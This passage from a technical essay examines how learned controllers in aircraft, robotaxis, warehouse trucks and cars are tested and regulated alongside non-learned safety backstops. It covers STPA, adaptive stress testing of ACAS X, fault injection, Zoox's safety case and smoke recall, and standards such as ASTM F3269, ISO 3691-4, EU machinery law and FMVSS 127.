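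*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) states that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The study it cites is about cars and counts miles, not hours, but neither amount of testing is feasible. Engineers therefore have to search deliberately for dangerous situations.

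### Analysing the control loop

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards on paper, before anyone builds the machine. It covers broken parts, but also accidents in which every part works as designed and the parts interact badly. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives.
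3. For each signal, ask what happens if it is missing, if it comes when it shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe case could arise, and write a requirement to prevent it.

Hobbs and colleagues applied this to a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft. A filter based on control barrier functions keeps the network's aircraft away from the leader and inside the test area. Behind the filter, a second monitor hands control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as roll and airspeed. The pilot can also take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues believe this was the first such analysis of a neural network with a runtime-assurance layer.

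Several results concern connections between the layers. In the control diagram, the network, the filter, the monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so a wrong position for the leader could mislead the network and the filter together. The analysis requires the leader to check that each value is reasonable before sending it, and the following aircraft to check it again. The pilot's one independent source is the view of the leader through the window, since the test takes place in daylight and clear weather.

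Another problem arises when the crew changes the boundary of the test area during a flight. If the new boundary is too close, the aircraft may already be in a state from which no command can keep it inside, and even a perfect filter would then fail at once. Hobbs and colleagues decided that the crew's interface must check the new boundary before the filter receives it.

The filter and the monitor can also interfere with each other. If the filter avoids the leader with a manoeuvre that exceeds the monitor's limits, the monitor switches off both the network and the filter. The filter therefore has to stay within those limits by some margin. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how large that margin should be.

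The analysis is less complete on what happens after a failure. If the filter can't produce a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the pilot. This suits a test flight, but the test is meant to prepare for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board. Many other requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task in itself.

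STPA also produces no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues write that designers should set acceptable rates of missed hazards and needless interventions, but they don't propose any. The quality of the hazard list depends on the people who write it, and this one covers only two aircraft with no other traffic nearby.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing hands part of that work to a search algorithm. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X. Their simulator contains the aircraft, the avoidance system and the pilots. At each step, the search chooses the random events, which here are the pilots' manoeuvres when they aren't following an instruction. Each simulated encounter receives a score:

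score = sum of ln(probability of each event) + result

The result is a large bonus if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. Otherwise it is minus the closest distance between the aircraft, which guides the search toward closer encounters. The logarithms lower the score for unlikely events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10 subtracts 2.3 points, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 subtracts 6.9. This steers the search toward collisions that follow from fairly ordinary flying.

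The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These are not failure rates, because the encounters started on courses likely to lead to a collision and the search was designed to cause one.

In one of the two-aircraft cases, ACAS X instructed one crew to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilot was still reacting, so the other aircraft was above by the time the pilot began to climb. A test of ACAS X without a pilot would not have revealed this problem, because the instruction was reasonable when the system issued it.

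The most important finding involved encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, settling which one climbs and which descends. If one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they go around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and got the same instruction, so they kept closing horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. Tests with only two aircraft could not have found this flaw. The developers already knew about it, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

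To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction. They found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. In one of the TCAS failures, the pilots' delayed responses fell out of step with the instructions, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to issue instructions late, which is also how it avoids needless ones.

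The simulations assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obey after a few seconds. The researchers judged that most of the failures would be very rare in real traffic.

The same method could test a learned agent with its backstop. The agent would take the pilot's place, and the search would choose sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. But the developers would have to model shared causes explicitly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that mud covers a lidar both layers use. The search should receive a penalty of 6.9 points for choosing this event. If the model treats the mud as two unrelated sensor faults, the penalty is 13.8 points, and the search will tend to avoid the failure that matters most.

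### Breaking a layer on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure. They might freeze a camera image, delay a message, cut the power to a computer or delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. With two layers, they can put the fault in several places.

| Where the fault is | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Agent only | Whether the backstop notices the hazard and acts in time |
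| Backstop only | Whether the agent copes alone, and whether anyone learns that the backstop has failed |
| A part that both use | Whether anything still prevents the collision |
| Nowhere | How often the backstop intervenes needlessly |

Engineers can create 300 misses by the learned agent in a simulator in a day instead of waiting to collect them. If the backstop handles every one, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 1% of such cases.

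Bansal and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in simulation, making an agent fail to detect a parked obstacle. The backstop succeeded in all ten runs, but its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, as with the ten Auto GCAS rescues.

The bigger weakness is that the fault affected only the agent. Its commands were wrong, but the backstop's lidar was clean and the weather was clear. A real miss may come from fog or a dirty sensor, which would affect the backstop too. A test that breaks only the agent therefore can't show whether the two fail independently, however many runs it includes. Zongo and Wei ran a harder test by corrupting the satellite positions that both the drones' agents and their filter relied on.

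Engineers can test the combination by injecting faults where they would really start. To imitate mud on a sensor, they can cover the sensor or degrade its raw data before it reaches the learned agent or the backstop. They also need to know how often each fault occurs, because a backstop that handles 299 of 300 faults will fail more often if the one it misses is common than if it is rare. These frequencies usually have to come from maintenance records and logs, so fault injection reduces the need for real driving but doesn't remove it.

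Zoox includes fault injection in the tests of its robotaxi's hardware and low-level software. Some of these tests connect real components to a simulated vehicle, and others use software alone. Zoox also tests the vehicle on a closed course. Zoox's outline of its testing doesn't mention tests that disable the main driving software and the collision checker together.

### Zoox's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Zoox published the framework for its safety case in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't supervise millions of test miles in it. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company therefore relied more on simulation and analysis than on distance driven.

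Zoox compares its estimated miles per collision, injury and death with US crash data, adjusted for the speeds and road types in its service area. Before each safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, it updates the estimates and checks that they still meet its targets.

Zoox gets the estimates from a search similar to adaptive stress testing. Its software looks for conditions in which a simulated collision is most likely, then tests variations of them. Zoox weights the results by how often its vehicles meet such conditions on real roads. Without the weighting, the vehicle would look far more dangerous than it is, because the search favors conditions that lead to collisions.

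Weighting also means that rare situations barely affect the overall result. Suppose the target is one injury per million miles, and a child runs out between two parked buses once every 100 million miles. Hitting the child every time would account for only 1% of the permitted injuries. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of rare avoidance scenarios, many of them involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In simulation, the robotaxi has to do at least as well in these as "nominal human drivers".

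This is a sensible addition, and it is probably the part of the framework that tests a backstop hardest. But the result depends on which scenarios are included and how the simulated human behaves. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a fair comparison needs a careful driver who adapts to the risks, because avoiding crashes takes more than quick reactions. A careful driver slows down next to parked buses before any child appears. A robotaxi that drives past at full speed could react faster than an ordinary driver and still hit a child whom the careful driver would have avoided.

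Zoox's head of system design told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving now give the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. This is plausible for collisions. The Next Web reports that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, and a count of that size fixes the rate to within about 18% if the mileage is known. But 3 million miles is too little driving to justify the same confidence about deaths. Even if nobody died in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one death per million miles, and the rate on US roads is roughly one per 80 million. The safety case for deaths therefore rests almost entirely on the simulations.

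The recall over undetected smoke, shortly before publication, gives an example of what such a framework can miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) dates the event to 20 June 2026 and adds that no traffic cones marked the fire scene. Once inside, the empty robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out with guidance from remote staff. Nobody was hurt. Zoox filed the recall on 8 July, five weeks before it published the framework. (The Next Web puts the gap at three weeks.)

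The recalled software had been on the road since 23 April. If Zoox was already using its approval process then, the software passed it. Zoox found no other event of this kind, and one event would barely have changed a frequency-based measure. A set of collision scenarios might not include smoke. Zoox could add smoke to its tests afterwards, but it couldn't have counted on thinking of it beforehand.

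Outsiders can't check the conclusion either. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web notes that the company doesn't define "significantly" or publish its current estimate. Axios points out that the framework is Zoox's own method, not an independent certification.

### Standards for aircraft and warehouse trucks

The clearest official support for a backstop is ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes a switching design, similar to Simplex, for a "complex function", such as a neural network, that engineers can't verify by the usual methods.

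Under F3269, engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, which the standard calls a recovery function, to a level that fits the risk. They can verify the complex function less thoroughly. The standard doesn't formally forbid a learned monitor, but its designers would have to verify it as thoroughly as any other monitor. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer adopts it.

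ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It requires them to detect people in their path and stop. Manufacturers test the detection with two cylinders. One roughly represents a body and lies on the floor. It is 20 centimetres in diameter and 60 centimetres long. The other roughly represents a leg and stands upright, and is 7 centimetres in diameter and 40 centimetres tall.

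The detection system also has to reach performance level d, which means at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A test by the rule of three would take 3 million hours, or 342 years for one truck. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts and the system's self-checks. This works well for a laser scanner with known components, but not for a neural network that misses someone in an unusual posture, because no component has failed.

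The standard therefore favours a non-learned layer in practice, without banning alternatives. It provides much less guidance on the navigation software. If a manufacturer replaces a conventional route planner with a learned one, the person-detection requirement stays the same.

### European law on machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Under the regulation, an independent assessment body must examine any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" before the component goes on sale. The manufacturer of an ordinary device that detects people, such as a laser scanner, can do the assessment itself if it follows the recognised standards completely.

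This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the backstop. If a learned agent only steers the robot and a conventional scanner protects people, the agent is not a safety component, so the special rule doesn't apply to it. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a trained camera system, that system may need the outside assessment. It is unclear from the wording whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before it is sold, since it no longer evolves in use.

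A second law, the AI Act, would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery, but an amendment to it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the amendment removed AI in products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products whose AI Act deadline was only postponed to August 2028, but the other accounts agree on the exclusion.

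Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the gap this leaves. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the amendment already exempts features that merely assist users, but only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A forklift's emergency brake would not meet that condition, so the warning seems to apply more to future changes than to this one.

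### Rules for cars

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking, makes a backstop compulsory. The rule dates from May 2024, and the amended version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers all new light vehicles. The system must brake for vehicles ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and it must avoid any contact in a series of track tests.

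The deadline for large carmakers is 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay both dates by two years. The announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 and 2030 dates still apply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) had already described carmakers as uncertain whether the rule would take effect, and in what form, because of a lawsuit and a government freeze on new regulations.

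NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

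The standard includes two tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These tests can catch a crude fault, but they give little information about how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. NHTSA is now asking for data on this. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained about systems that brake for the shadows of bridges and for guardrails on bends.

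Standard 127 tests what the car does, so a carmaker may use a fixed rule, a neural network or both. It doesn't require the braking system to be separate from a learned driver. The proposal would add a check that the system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver, but the alert would be of little use in a car without a human driver.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. The car must make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, and is expected to avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and has the car tested. The regulation allows the same software to do both the normal driving and the emergency manoeuvre. A broader UN draft on automated driving relies on a safety case, an audit and reports from vehicles in use, and also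 lets the manufacturer choose the architecture.

None of these rules sets a limit on how often both layers may miss the same hazard.

| Rule | What it requires | Position on a non-learned backstop |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | A verified monitor and recovery function around a complex one | Favours it by design |
| ISO 3691-4 | Person detection with at most one dangerous failure per million hours | Favours it in practice |
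| EU Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Favours it by making the alternative more costly |
| US Standard 127 | Automatic braking that passes track tests | Silent on whether the system is learned or separate |
| UN Regulation 157 | An emergency manoeuvre and an audited safety concept | Silent on whether the system is learned or separate |
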